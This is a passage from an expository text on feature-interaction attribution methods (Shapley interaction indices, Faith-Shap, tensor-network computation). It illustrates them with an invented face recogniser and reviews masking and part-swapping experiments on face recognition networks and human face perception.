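The usual starting point is the pairwise interaction from the section on redundancy. This four-score difference shows how much the presence of one region changes what the other adds when a set T of other regions is already visible. For the eyes and mouth, it is 0.40 whether the nose is hidden or visible. In a real network it usually varies with T, so an index has to average it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the formulas for three such averages. If an index stops at pairs, n is the number of regions and t is the number of regions in T, the weights are:

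| Index | Weight of each set T | Weight with three regions: third hidden | Third visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | t! (n − 2 − t)! / (n − 1)! | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 2 × t! (n − 1 − t)! / n! | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 × (t + 1)! (n − 1 − t)! / (n + 1)! | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, gives every size of T the same total weight. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes the same score as a bonus for forming a team. To calculate it, they merge the two regions into one and find its Shapley value, then subtract the Shapley value that each region would have if the other stayed hidden. For the eyes and mouth, this gives 0.40 − 0 − 0 = 0.40.

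The Shapley-Taylor index uses the same random orders of regions as the Shapley value. In each order, T contains the regions that appear before both members of the pair. With three regions, the region outside the pair comes first in one third of the orders.

Faith-Shap fits scores for single regions and pairs so that their sums come as close as possible to the masked scores. It minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and requires an exact match for the blank and complete photographs. With scores for single regions only, the same fit produces the Shapley value.

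All three indices assign 0.40 to the eyes and mouth as a pair and zero to the other pairs, because the weighted average of two values of 0.40 is 0.40 whatever the weights. They differ in how they score single regions. The Shapley interaction index keeps each region's Shapley value of 0.20, so its scores add up to 1.00 for a rise of 0.60. It counts the 0.40 twice, in the pair's score and again in the separate scores for the eyes and mouth. The other two indices assign 0.20 to the nose and zero to the eyes and mouth individually, so their scores add up to 0.60.

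### Integrated Hessians

Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee extended Integrated Gradients to pairs of regions in 2020. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives each region an attribution, and the second divides that attribution among the regions that influence it.

This divides the interaction effect. In the invented recogniser, the first pass gives the eyes 0.20 × eyes × mouth. The second pass splits this product equally, with 0.10 going to the eyes and 0.10 to the influence of the mouth. The mouth's attribution splits the same way. The pair therefore gets 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and the eyes and the mouth each get 0.10 as independent effects, although neither has any effect alone. The scores still add up to 0.40, but a reader would see only half of the interaction.

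The formula also relies on second derivatives. For the ReLU version of the recogniser, these are zero wherever they exist, so the formula assigns zero to the pair.

### Summarising a three-way effect as pairs

Suppose a network's confidence rises by 0.30 when the nose, eyes and mouth are all visible, and any smaller set leaves it unchanged. An index that stops at pairs has nowhere to put this effect. For each pair, the four-score difference is 0 with the third region hidden and 0.30 with it visible, so the weights in the table give:

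- Shapley interaction index: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.30 = 0.15 per pair
- Shapley-Taylor index: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.10 per pair
- Faith-Shap: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.30 = 0.15 per pair

The single regions get 0.10, 0 and −0.05 respectively. The reason for the negative score becomes clear if we try to rebuild the confidence from each set of scores:

| Visible regions | Actual rise | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Faith-Shap |
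|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| two | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| three | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The values of the Shapley interaction index are not designed to sum to the model's output. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the true independent effects, which are zero, and divides the whole three-way effect among the pairs. Its predictions are therefore exact when one region is visible and 0.10 too high when two are. Faith-Shap spreads the error across all partly masked faces, so the prediction for each is off by 0.05. It gives the nose an independent effect of −0.05, but this is only a correction that improves the fit and is not evidence that the nose counts against the match.

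k-SII corrects the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of each pair's score from each member's Shapley value. Here that gives 0.10 − 0.075 − 0.075 = −0.05, the same as Faith-Shap. The two methods match only in small examples. For an effect of 0.30 that needs four regions, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.10, Faith-Shap gives it 0.09, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives it 0.05.

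### When the indices disagree about the sign

Tsai and colleagues give the example of a project with eleven possible workers. The project produces nothing with fewer than two workers. With two or more, each worker adds 1 to the output and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. The score for a pair of workers is −0.091 with Faith-Shap, 0 with the Shapley interaction index and +0.10 with the Shapley-Taylor index.

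This is because the four-score difference depends on how many other people are working. With nobody else it is 1.9, because the second person makes the project possible. With one other person it is −1.1, and with two or more it is −0.1. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the case with nobody else a weight of 2/11, the Shapley interaction index 1/10 and Faith-Shap 1/22. Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the natural answer because it describes almost every team, but the 1.9 matters more to someone deciding whether to start the project.

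The completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity axioms all extend to groups, but several indices satisfy the extended versions, so each index needs another requirement to single it out. The Shapley interaction index gives up completeness and uses a rule that derives group scores from single scores. The Shapley-Taylor index requires that the effects of groups too large to report go entirely to the largest reported groups. Faith-Shap requires the best fit to the masked scores, which also involves choosing how to weight them, and weighting them all equally gives different results.

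The Shapley-Taylor index has a practical disadvantage for photographs. When it scores a pair, a third of the other regions are visible on average, compared with half for the other two indices. It therefore relies more on nearly blank faces, and Picard and colleagues found that networks treat such images as unfamiliar.

### Four inputs and six labels

Oh keeps one entry per region but splits it into parts. The method needs the photograph to be explained and a background example, which supplies the replacement for anything removed. For each region, it scores four hybrid inputs: the complete photograph, the photograph with only that region replaced, the background with only that region inserted, and the background itself. The difference between the two photograph scores is the region's in-context effect, and the difference between the two background scores is its standalone effect. Oh also calculates:

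effect of the rest = score(photograph without the region) − score

interaction effect = in-context effect − standalone effect

Oh averages each quantity over 100 or 200 background examples, then assigns one of six labels by applying the rules below in order. The face examples are the invented ones from earlier sections, with a blank background and effects below 0.02 ignored.

| Label | Rule | Example: standalone and in-context effects |
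|---|---|---|
| inactive | neither effect is large enough to matter | a region the network ignores: 0 and 0 |
| standalone | the two effects are nearly equal | nose: 0.20 and 0.20 |
| reversed | the two effects have opposite signs | grimacing mouth: 0.05 and −0.30 |
| amplified | the in-context effect is larger | eyes that need the mouth: 0 and 0.40 |
| redundant | the in-context effect is smaller, and the rest alone supplies at least half of what was lost | left eye beside a matching right eye: 0.40 and 0 |
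| gated | the in-context effect is smaller, and the rest does not supply the loss | eyes above a distorted mouth: 0.60 and 0.30 |

The last two rows show two cases that a reader could not distinguish by their negative interaction effects alone. The right eye alone raises the confidence by 0.40, so it replaces what the left eye would have added. The distorted mouth alone adds nothing and only suppresses the effect of the eyes.

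### Why an OR and an AND can share a score

Oh gives an example in which even the size of the interaction is no help. Suppose the eyes and the mouth are each uncovered in half of the background photographs, independently of each other. One network outputs 1 if either is uncovered, and the person in the photograph has both uncovered. Another network outputs 1 only if both are uncovered, and the person's mouth is covered. The average scores are:

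| | Either is enough, both uncovered | Both needed, mouth covered |
|---|---|---|
| background | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| only the eyes from the photograph | 1 | 0.50 |
| only the mouth from the photograph | 1 | 0 |
| complete photograph | 1 | 0 |
| interaction effect | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The eyes have a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0 in both columns. The in-context effect is 0 in the first column because the uncovered mouth is already enough for the full score, and in the second because the full score is impossible with the mouth covered. Only the effect of the rest distinguishes the two columns. It is +0.25 in the first and −0.25 in the second, so the eyes are redundant in one photograph and gated in the other.

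### How well the labels work

All of Oh's tests use tabular data or invented functions, so they provide no direct evidence about images. On functions with known interactions, the method found the interacting pairs almost perfectly when it could query the function itself. When it was used to explain models trained on noisy data from those functions, 86 to 91 per cent of its top-ranked pairs were real, compared with 94 to 95 per cent for k-SII. A dedicated index is therefore a better choice for someone who only wants to know which features interact.

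The labels do better at showing how a feature interacts. Oh tested them on trained models where the right label was known from the original function. They were correct in 86 to 88 per cent of cases overall, but in only about three quarters of the redundant and gated cases. The sign and size of the k-SII scores never distinguished redundant cases from gated ones. However, k-SII did as well as Oh's method once Oh added the total attribution of all other features and applied the same rules. The comparison with the rest of the input is therefore the useful part, and it works with either set of scores.

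On real data, the share of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values but different labels ranged from 45 per cent for medical insurance charges to 57 per cent for California house prices. These figures exclude inactive features and labels that changed in more than a fifth of random resamplings. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted alone in one and was amplified in the other.

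In the insurance model, smoking raised the predicted charge by a large amount on its own. Its interaction with the rest of the record added another 7,198 dollars on average for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted 8,804 dollars for the other smokers.

The labels depend on how small an effect the investigator decides to ignore. With Oh's default threshold (a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output), 95 per cent of the labels on trained models matched those on the true function. With a threshold ten times lower, only 60 to 70 per cent matched.

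Oh's label can also miss interactions that cancel. Suppose the eyes add 0.20 alone, 0.20 more when the nose is visible, and 0.20 less when the mouth is visible. Their standalone and in-context effects are both 0.20, so they are labeled "standalone" even though they interact with both other regions. The label describes a region's relation to all the others together and doesn't show which ones it interacts with.

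If the investigator uses one fixed filler, the method needs only 42 scores for twenty regions: one for the blank photograph, one for the complete photograph, one for each region alone and one for each region missing. If the investigator instead uses 100 background examples per region, as in Oh's tests, it needs about 6,000.

### Calculating scores for many regions

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of regions:

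| Scores reported | 3 regions | 20 regions | 49 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| single regions | 3 | 20 | 49 |
| single regions and pairs | 6 | 210 | 1,225 |
| groups of up to three | 7 | 1,350 | 19,649 |
| all groups | 7 | 1,048,575 | about 563 trillion |

Limiting the size of the groups shortens the report, but the exact scores still depend on every masked version of the input. *Sampling* estimates the scores from a random selection of versions. Tsai and colleagues tested it on 15-word film reviews, each with 32,768 masked versions. Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations of the language model to bring the average squared error of its pair scores below 0.001, compared with 2,781 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Faith-Shap needed fewer because its scores come from a regression, which can use each masked version to estimate many pairs at once.

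Several recent methods use *tensor networks*, which store a huge table of numbers as a set of small linked tables. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses them to calculate exact Faith-Shap scores. The weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on the sizes of groups, so the algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep two running counts. With 20 features, it calculated the scores of all groups of up to three in about 8 seconds. An existing exact program ran out of memory at 16 features. But the algorithm needs the complete table of masked scores, which has more than a million entries for 20 features, and Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features. For a large face recognition network, producing the table would take far longer than processing it.

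Compression matters because the form of the table of masked scores affects how hard it is to calculate Shapley-Taylor scores. Hasegawa and Okada (2025) prove in *Interaction Tensor SHAP* that parallel computers can calculate these scores quickly if the table has the form of a *tensor train*, a chain of small tables. They also prove that the calculation is intractable in general for tensor networks of arbitrary shape. Experiments are needed to determine whether a face recognition network's table is close to a tensor train.

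*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids the full table by training a tensor network to imitate the model near the input, then calculating the scores exactly on that network. On synthetic functions of 50 features, this took about 20 milliseconds per input after training, compared with 447 milliseconds for a sampling method. The experiments also went up to 100 features, but at that size they tested whether the method found the few features that mattered, not whether it found interactions.

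On real data, the interaction scores were much less reliable than the single ones. For a diabetes dataset, the researchers measured agreement with the exact scores by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| tensor-network stand-in | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| sampling, 1,000 evaluations | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 |

The stand-in was much faster, but neither method gave usable scores for triples. Heidari and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this. If the stand-in misses every masked score by at most e, a single feature's score can be wrong by up to 2e, a pair's by up to 4e and a triple's by up to 8e. Interaction effects are also often smaller than single effects, so the same error hides more of them.

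Accuracy improves when the stand-in has a suitable structure. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains networks that classify molecules, using a stand-in whose small tables are linked in the same pattern as the atoms. For molecules of up to 20 atoms, the similarity with the exact pair scores was 0.96 to 0.97. Training can be slow, so a single explanation took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 for an exact method designed for such networks. The two methods took about the same total time for 20 explanations of the same molecule, and the stand-in was much faster for 50. With less training and a graphics processor, training took only about 4 seconds, and the stand-in was faster for more than five explanations. Linking the tables in the pattern of the bonds relies on most interactions being local. In a face, the eyes and mouth are some distance apart, so a grid that links only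 neighbouring patches might represent their interaction poorly.

*Sparse search* instead assumes that most interactions are close to zero. One such program, ProxySPEX, fits a simpler model to the masked scores and looks for a few influential groups. Oh's version first ranks the features by how much each interacts with all the others, then calculates pair scores only among the top twelve. With five interacting pairs hidden among 200 features, the first step kept all ten features in those pairs, but the second step found only 61 per cent of the pairs and took about 15 seconds per input. This approach would work poorly on a network that combines many weak interactions.

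### Choosing a group of pixels

An investigator who wants to know which parts of a photograph are enough for recognition may not need any interaction scores. Sumiyasu and colleagues developed a method in 2024 that chooses a group directly. It starts with a fully masked image and reveals the patch that gives the highest confidence. At each later step, it tries every remaining patch beside those already visible and keeps the best one. The gain from a new patch is

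standalone effect of the patch + interaction between the patch and the group already chosen

so a patch that repeats visible evidence gains little. To show this, the researchers trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, where the correct answer is the sum of the different digits. A second 2 adds nothing, however clearly the network can read it, and the method chose patches with new digits more often than a ranking by Shapley values did.

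For an image of 196 patches, the procedure takes at most 19,306 evaluations, while exact Shapley values would take 2¹⁹⁶. With only 4 per cent of the patches visible, a vision transformer reached 90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs when the procedure chose the patches, and 25 per cent when they were chosen by Shapley value. The new method has an advantage in this test because it chooses patches by the confidence they produce, and the test measures whether those patches produce the right answer.

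The method can miss interaction effects because each step tests adding only one region. If two regions raise the confidence only when both are visible, neither appears useful until the other has been revealed. In the invented recogniser, the method reveals the nose first, because only the nose raises the confidence on its own. Adding either the eyes or the mouth next has no effect, so the first two regions give a confidence of 0.30, whereas the eyes and mouth together would have given 0.50.

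Sumiyasu and colleagues also run the procedure in reverse, removing the patches whose loss lowers the confidence most. This finds the eyes or the mouth immediately, since hiding either lowers the confidence by 0.40. But it has the opposite weakness: if two eyes are interchangeable, both appear unimportant because hiding either one changes nothing. Running both versions gives some protection, and their results differed in the researchers' examples. For a photograph of a duck, the first version revealed patches of the sea as well as the bird, while the second removed only patches of the bird.

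### How much detail a reader can use

Group scores can correct a misunderstanding left by single scores, which cannot show how features interact. In a film review that Tsai and colleagues analysed, the words "never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive rating, but their interaction counted towards one, with a score of 0.818.

Reporting each interaction separately gives the reader more scores to read. For a face divided into five regions, single regions and pairs give 15 scores, which fit in a small table. For 49 patches they give 1,225, too many to read for each photograph. Zhang, Xie and colleagues instead summarise all the interactions in a set of regions as one number. They find the division of the set into teams that gives the largest total interaction and the one that gives the smallest, and report the difference between the two totals. If two pairs among four regions have interactions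 of +0.20 and two other pairs have −0.20, the plain total is zero but this measure is 0.80. The measure shows that strong interactions exist, but not which regions they involve.

Listing only the strongest pairs also shortens the report. The listed scores then don't add up to the rise in confidence, so the list should include the amount left out. Oh's labels are even shorter, with one word per region, and a reader can follow up an unexpected label by calculating the scores for that region's pairs. Oh has not yet tested whether the labels help people predict what a model will do.

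For a few named parts of a face, reporting every pair seems worth the space, provided the investigator also checks how well the scores reproduce the masked confidences. With Faith-Shap, a pure three-way effect of 0.30 would show up in that check as errors of 0.05, even though the list of pairs looked complete.

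## What experiments on face recognition networks show

Measuring the interaction effect of two regions takes four scores. Many experiments on face recognition networks record fewer, because the researchers want to know which part of the face matters most, not how the parts combine. They hide one part at a time, or show one part alone, and rank the parts by the resulting scores.

### Six patches and six separate networks

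To protect people's privacy, Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (*VOIDFace*, 2025) trained a recognition system that never processes a complete face. Software cuts six patches out of each photograph (two eyes, two eyebrows, the nose and the mouth) and resizes each to 96 pixels square. A separate small network turns each patch into 512 numbers, and one final layer combines the six lists into a single template. They trained the system on about 1.16 million photographs of 8,628 people, filtered to favour frontal views.

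Muhammed and colleagues then tested the system on standard sets of photograph pairs. They first blanked all but one of the six patches, and later blanked only one. The nose alone gave the highest accuracy, and blanking it lowered accuracy the most. Blanking the mouth or an eyebrow lowered accuracy a little, and blanking either eye usually did not lower it. They present these results as curves, without a number for each patch.

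The two tests roughly correspond to Oh's standalone and in-context effects, with accuracy as the output. An eye alone still allowed some recognition, in some settings about as much as the mouth or an eyebrow, yet the system could still recognize faces without it. This suggests redundancy, but the tests can't show which patches make up for the hidden eye. It could be the other eye, the eyebrow above, or the nose and mouth together. Six patches can be shown or hidden in 64 combinations, and the tests cover 13 of them, none with exactly two patches hidden. Hiding both eyes at once would have shown whether each makes up for the loss of the other.

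The system's structure also limits how the patches can interact. If the final layer only multiplies and adds, as a plain fully connected layer does, the template is a sum:

template = constant + nose contribution + mouth contribution + contributions of the eyes and eyebrows

Each contribution is a list of 512 numbers that depends on only one patch, so the template contains no interaction effects between patches. A middle layer in an ordinary network could respond to a particular pair of eyes above a particular mouth, but here the eyes and mouth are processed separately until the last step. The patches are also cut out and resized beforehand, so the networks get no direct information about the distances between patches.

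Interactions can still arise when the system compares two templates. Dividing by the templates' lengths creates some, as in the earlier cosine example. Blanking the same patches in both photographs creates more, because the numerator of the cosine formula multiplies one template by the other. The numerator therefore includes the product of the first photograph's nose contribution and the second photograph's mouth contribution. Blanking either the nose or the mouth changes that product, so it is part of their interaction effect. VOIDFace is good evidence that a nose carries a lot of information about identity, but poor evidence about whether an ordinary network uses the eyes and mouth together.

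### Hiding one part of a complete face

Zhang and colleagues hid parts of complete faces from an ordinary network, the ResNet-101 that identifies 512 people. They trained it three times, on three sets of people, using only unmasked photographs. On average, it identified 86.5 per cent of new unmasked photographs correctly. Setting the pixels of one feature to zero lowered this accuracy considerably:

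| Hidden feature | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| eyebrows | 43.0 |
| eyes | 30.1 |
| mouth | 20.3 |
| nose | 14.5 |

The masks for the eyes, mouth and nose each covered 800 pixels, and the eyebrow masks covered only 400, so mask size does not explain the order.

The four losses add up to 107.9 points, although accuracy could fall by only 86.5. We can therefore infer an interaction without masking features jointly. If we hid the four features one after another, and each lowered accuracy by at least as much as it does when the rest of the face is visible, accuracy would fall below zero. So hiding at least one feature must lower accuracy less once others are hidden. That feature contributes more when the others are visible, which is a positive interaction in the accuracy. The summed losses exceed the possible loss in each of the three sets of people, by between 11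 and 30 points.

However, accuracy measures only whether each photograph is identified correctly. Suppose that hiding the eyes and hiding the mouth in a photograph each lower the right person's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever else is visible, and that either reduction is enough to put someone else ahead. The network then gets the photograph wrong if either part is hidden, and hiding both still produces only one error. The positive interaction may therefore come from counting correct answers, even if the effects of the parts simply add up in the network's scores.

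Zhang and colleagues also hid features in combination and reported synergy among them. This would be synergy in the sense used here only if the joint loss were smaller than the sum of the separate losses. A larger joint loss would indicate redundancy, as in the earlier tables of damage.

A more recent masking experiment measured similarity instead of accuracy. In *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026) wanted to know which region to hide in a test set for software that repaints missing parts of faces. They drew non-overlapping rectangles around the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of celebrities, hid one rectangle at a time, and compared each masked photograph with the original. Hiding the eyes lowered the cosine similarity most, followed by the nose and then the mouth. They show the spread of similarities for each mask but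 give no averages.

These are leave-one-out effects, measured by comparing a photograph with itself, so the similarity starts at exactly 1 and a temporary shadow on the nose counts as much as the nose's shape. A second photograph of the same person would be a better reference, because only features that persist across photographs help with recognition.

### Why the nose and the eyes change places

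A study that calculated heat maps also ranked the nose above the eyes. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) analysed nine trained networks with 10 to 20 photographs of each of 1,000 people. For two photographs of the same person, they calculated how the similarity would change with each activation in a network's early layers, kept the positive slopes and multiplied them by the activations. They then used software that labels the parts of a face to find which parts contained the most influential 1 per cent of pixels. The nose accounted for 18.9 to 29.7 per cent of these pixels, depending on the network.

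| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammed and colleagues | one patch shown or blanked, with each eye separate | accuracy at matching pairs | nose first, either eye usually dispensable |
| Zhang and colleagues | one feature set to zero | correct identifications among 512 people | eyebrows, eyes, mouth, nose |
| Santos and colleagues | one rectangle hidden, with extra padding for the eyes | similarity to the same photograph | eyes, nose, mouth |
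| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | nothing hidden for the heat maps | share of the most influential pixels | nose above eyes |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study defined "the eyes". VOIDFace blanked one eye and left the other, which is nearly identical, visible. Santos and colleagues covered both eyes with a padded box that may also have hidden some of the surrounding skin or eyebrows. A network that can use either eye, like the one in the earlier example, would produce both results.

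Larger parts of the face tend to contain a larger share of the influential pixels in a heat map because they cover more area. For one person whose results Borsukiewicz and colleagues break down, the nose contained 17.6 per cent of the influential pixels on average and the two eyes 4.4 per cent together. But a nose covers much more of a photograph than two eyes do, so these figures don't show which has more influence per pixel. The nose's share for that person also varied widely, from 4 to 44 per cent.

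VOIDFace may rely more on the nose for other reasons. Its designers gave the nose a network as large as the one for each eye, and they selected frontal photographs. The outline of a nose changes when the head turns, so the nose is probably a more consistent cue in frontal photographs than in ordinary snapshots. The filler used to hide a feature may also affect the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues blurred features instead of blacking them out, they found that the presence of eyebrows mattered more than their fine detail, whereas for the other features the detail mattered too. The eyebrows might therefore have ranked lower in an experiment that used only blur.

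The experiments address different questions, so no single ranking would answer them all. For example, the VOIDFace results for one eye would mislead someone who wanted to know how sunglasses affect a network.

Rankings may also differ from person to person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared heat maps on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. In the six networks for which they list values by layer, the overlap was 0.20 to 0.57 for photographs of the same person and 0.04 to 0.13 for different people. Misalignment may explain part of this gap, because they describe aligning each person's photographs with one another but not with other people's. Using a second measure that tolerates some misalignment, they also found much larger differences between people than between photographs of the same person.

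The researchers checked the heat maps by covering the most influential 1 per cent of pixels. This lowered the similarity by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen pixels. The check confirms that the highlighted pixels matter as a set, but because they were all covered at once, it can't show whether the pixels on the nose would have mattered without those around the eyes.

### Swapping parts between two faces

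In an earlier experiment, *What makes you, you?*, Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) replaced parts of one person's face with another's. They used four photographs each of 25 men and 25 women. They fitted a three-dimensional face model to the donor's and recipient's photographs, copied the chosen part from the donor to the recipient, and blended its edges into the recipient's skin. They counted the eyebrows as part of the eyes. The recipient's hair and background always stayed in place.

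They first gave the edited photographs to VGG-Face, a network trained to identify 2,622 people, and recorded its top answer. They then repeated the test with three networks that produce templates, matching each edited face to the most similar of 50 stored photographs. The figures are percentages of edited faces:

| Part swapped | VGG-Face names the recipient | VGG-Face names the donor | InceptionV1 picks the donor | ResNet50 picks the donor | SENet picks the donor |
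|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole face | 3.65 | 37.80 | 86.6 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| eyes and eyebrows | 32.92 | 1.12 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| nose | 91.64 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| mouth | 92.45 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The three later networks identify the donor far more often. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to training on tighter crops, which leave out more of the hair and background. Having fewer candidates may also contribute, because the donor has to outscore only 49 other people instead of 2,621. With VGG-Face, more than half of the complete swaps produced neither the donor's name nor the recipient's.

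In VGG-Face, swapping the three parts separately produces the donor's name in 1.12 per cent of cases, while swapping the whole face does so in 37.80 per cent. The difference suggests strong synergy, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, a complete swap also transfers the cheeks, forehead and chin, which adds evidence that none of the partial swaps contain. Second, naming the donor requires crossing a threshold, because the donor's score must exceed everyone else's.

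The same pattern can occur without any interactions. Suppose the recipient's raw score begins 10 points above the donor's, and everyone else scores far lower than both. Each swap reduces the recipient's lead by a fixed amount: 5 points for the eyes, 2 for the nose, 2 for the mouth and 3 for the remaining skin.

| Part swapped | Recipient's lead | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | recipient |
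| eyes | 5 | recipient |
| nose | 8 | recipient |
| mouth | 8 | recipient |
| eyes, nose and mouth | 1 | recipient |
| whole face | −2 | donor |

In this example the effects add up exactly, but an investigator who recorded only the network's top answer would find that swapping any one of the three parts never changes it, while swapping the whole face always does. Even swapping all three parts together isn't enough to change the answer unless the skin is swapped too. Ferrari and colleagues didn't swap pairs of parts, or all three without the surrounding skin, so their data can't rule out effects that simply add up.

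The same experiment suggests little synergy if one counts how often the network stops identifying the recipient, rather than how often it identifies the donor, which suggests overwhelming synergy. VGG-Face identified the recipient in 96.15 per cent of unedited photographs. Swapping the eyes lowered this by 63.2 points, the nose by 4.5 and the mouth by 3.7, a total of 71.4. The complete swap lowered it by 92.5. Adding the effects of the separate swaps therefore accounts for most of the loss, and the other 21 points could come from the skin, from interactions or from both.

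The researchers also swapped parts between photographs of the same person to test how much damage the editing does. Swapping the nose this way lowered accuracy from 96.42 to 92.72 per cent, a loss of 3.7 points. A stranger's nose lowered it by only 4.5 points, so most of the nose's apparent effect may come from visible seams and mismatched lighting. For the eyes, the same-person swap lowered accuracy by about 2 points and a stranger's eyes lowered it by 63, so the importance of the eye region in this experiment is well supported. However, the blending may have exaggerated the difference between eyes and nose. It adapts the copied part to the recipient's skin tone, and a nose, being mostly skin, probably loses more of its owner's appearance that way than dark eyebrows do.

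### Surgical masks

The pandemic led to much larger tests, in which a mask hid the nose and mouth together. In 2020, NIST tested 89 commercial algorithms, all submitted before the pandemic, on photographs with digitally added face masks. According to its report, the algorithms compared an ordinary portrait with a masked webcam photograph of the same person. Even the best algorithms failed to match between 5 and 50 per cent of these pairs. NIST used nine kinds of mask, some covering only the mouth and nose and others the whole lower face, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

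The error rate measures the combined effect of hiding everything under the mask. In the invented recogniser, a mask would lower the confidence from 0.70 to 0.10, but those two numbers wouldn't show that 0.20 of the loss came from the nose and 0.40 from the interaction between the mouth and the eyes. A network in which the nose alone contributed 0.60 would lose the same amount. The masks varied in how much of the nose they covered. Comparing a mask that leaves the nose visible with an otherwise identical one that hides it would show what the nose adds when the mouth is hidden. The data would still include no faces with the nose hidden and the mouth visible.

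Algorithms submitted later did better. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* says error rates on masked faces fell by about a quarter on average, and credits developers who trained their algorithms for masks. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, are more cautious. They found evidence that a number of developers had adapted their algorithms, but did not know which algorithms were designed with face coverings in mind. If training did cause the improvement, the accuracy lost when the nose and mouth are covered depends on what a network has learned as well as on the face. An interaction effect measured in one version of a product may not hold in the next.

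### What saliency maps leave out

A *saliency map* colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. To make theirs, Lu and colleagues use random masks that hide several regions at once, so the recorded similarity scores contain information about interactions between regions. They then correlate each pixel's visibility with the similarity score, which discards this information because it averages over whatever else the masks hid.

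Applying the same calculation to whole regions shows the loss. If masks hide each face region independently half the time, the invented recogniser's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the visibility of the nose, the eyes and the mouth alike, so the map would be one even colour. The map also can't distinguish two regions that raise the score only when both are visible from two regions where either one is enough. If the increase is 0.40, each region has a correlation of 0.58 in both cases.

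Lu and colleagues tested their maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels from photographs and measuring how quickly verification accuracy fell. They also applied the method to a network with random weights and confirmed that the maps became meaningless. These are sensible checks that the map depends on the network, but neither would detect a missing interaction, because a map can rank the right pixels highest without showing how they combine.

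Maps for verification also differ in whether one photograph or both are masked. Lu and colleagues mask one photograph at a time because a system may accept two unrelated faces as a match if both carry the same mask. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, hide the same area in both photographs to find out whether the network treats those areas as similar. The results are not interchangeable, because hiding both noses can raise the similarity if the noses differ.

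Doh and colleagues come closer to measuring joint effects. They divide the image into 13 areas, including the background, and hide each one separately. In a second procedure, called greedy removal, they hide the area whose removal lowers the similarity most, keep it hidden, and repeat the search among the remaining areas. In their example, they stop when another removal changes the similarity by only 0.009.

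Comparing the two procedures would reveal interactions. Suppose hiding the mouth lowers the score by 0.10 on a complete face but by only 0.02 when the eyes are already hidden. The difference, 0.08, is the interaction between the mouth and the eyes when all other areas are visible. But the researchers divide each contribution by the area's size, so that large areas don't dominate, and offer a map that averages the two procedures, which hides this difference. Greedy removal also follows only one path through the 8,192 possible combinations of 13 visible or hidden areas.

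They liken single removal to processing individual features, and greedy removal to processing relations between features, such as the distance between the eyes. The second comparison is loose because hiding both eyes removes their appearance as well as the distance between them, so a large effect may not involve distance. Strehle and colleagues tested the role of distance more directly by moving the eyes while keeping their appearance.

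### How psychologists test parts and wholes

Psychologists have worked on the same problem with people for decades, and three of their tests are useful for comparison.

In the *part-whole test*, people study a face and later choose between two versions of it that differ in one part, such as the eyes. They see either the two whole faces or only the part that differs. They usually choose more accurately when they see whole faces, even though the faces are otherwise identical.

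The *composite test* relies on the bottom half of a face interfering with how people judge the top half. When two identical top halves are joined to different bottom halves, people often report that the tops differ. They make this mistake less often when the halves are misaligned.

The *summation test* comes closest to measuring an interaction effect. It compares how well people use several parts together with a prediction from how well they use each part alone. If two parts give independent evidence and the observer combines it as well as possible, the squares of the separate sensitivities add up to the square of the combined sensitivity. Parts with sensitivities of 3 and 4 should then give 5 together, rather than 7. A result of 5 is better than either part alone, but it shows only that the observer had more information, and a result above 5 would be needed to show synergy.

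Experiments of this kind have given conflicting results for people:

- Jason Gold, Patrick Mundy and Bosco Tjan asked people to identify faces from the nose, the mouth or one eye, then used a formula to predict their performance with the whole face. According to USC Dornsife, the college where Tjan worked, people did slightly worse than predicted.
- Shen and Palmeri (2015) found the opposite, as Logan, Gordon and Loffler (2019), in *From individual features to full faces*, explain. People did better with the parts together than the separate results predicted, which Shen and Palmeri took as evidence of synergy.
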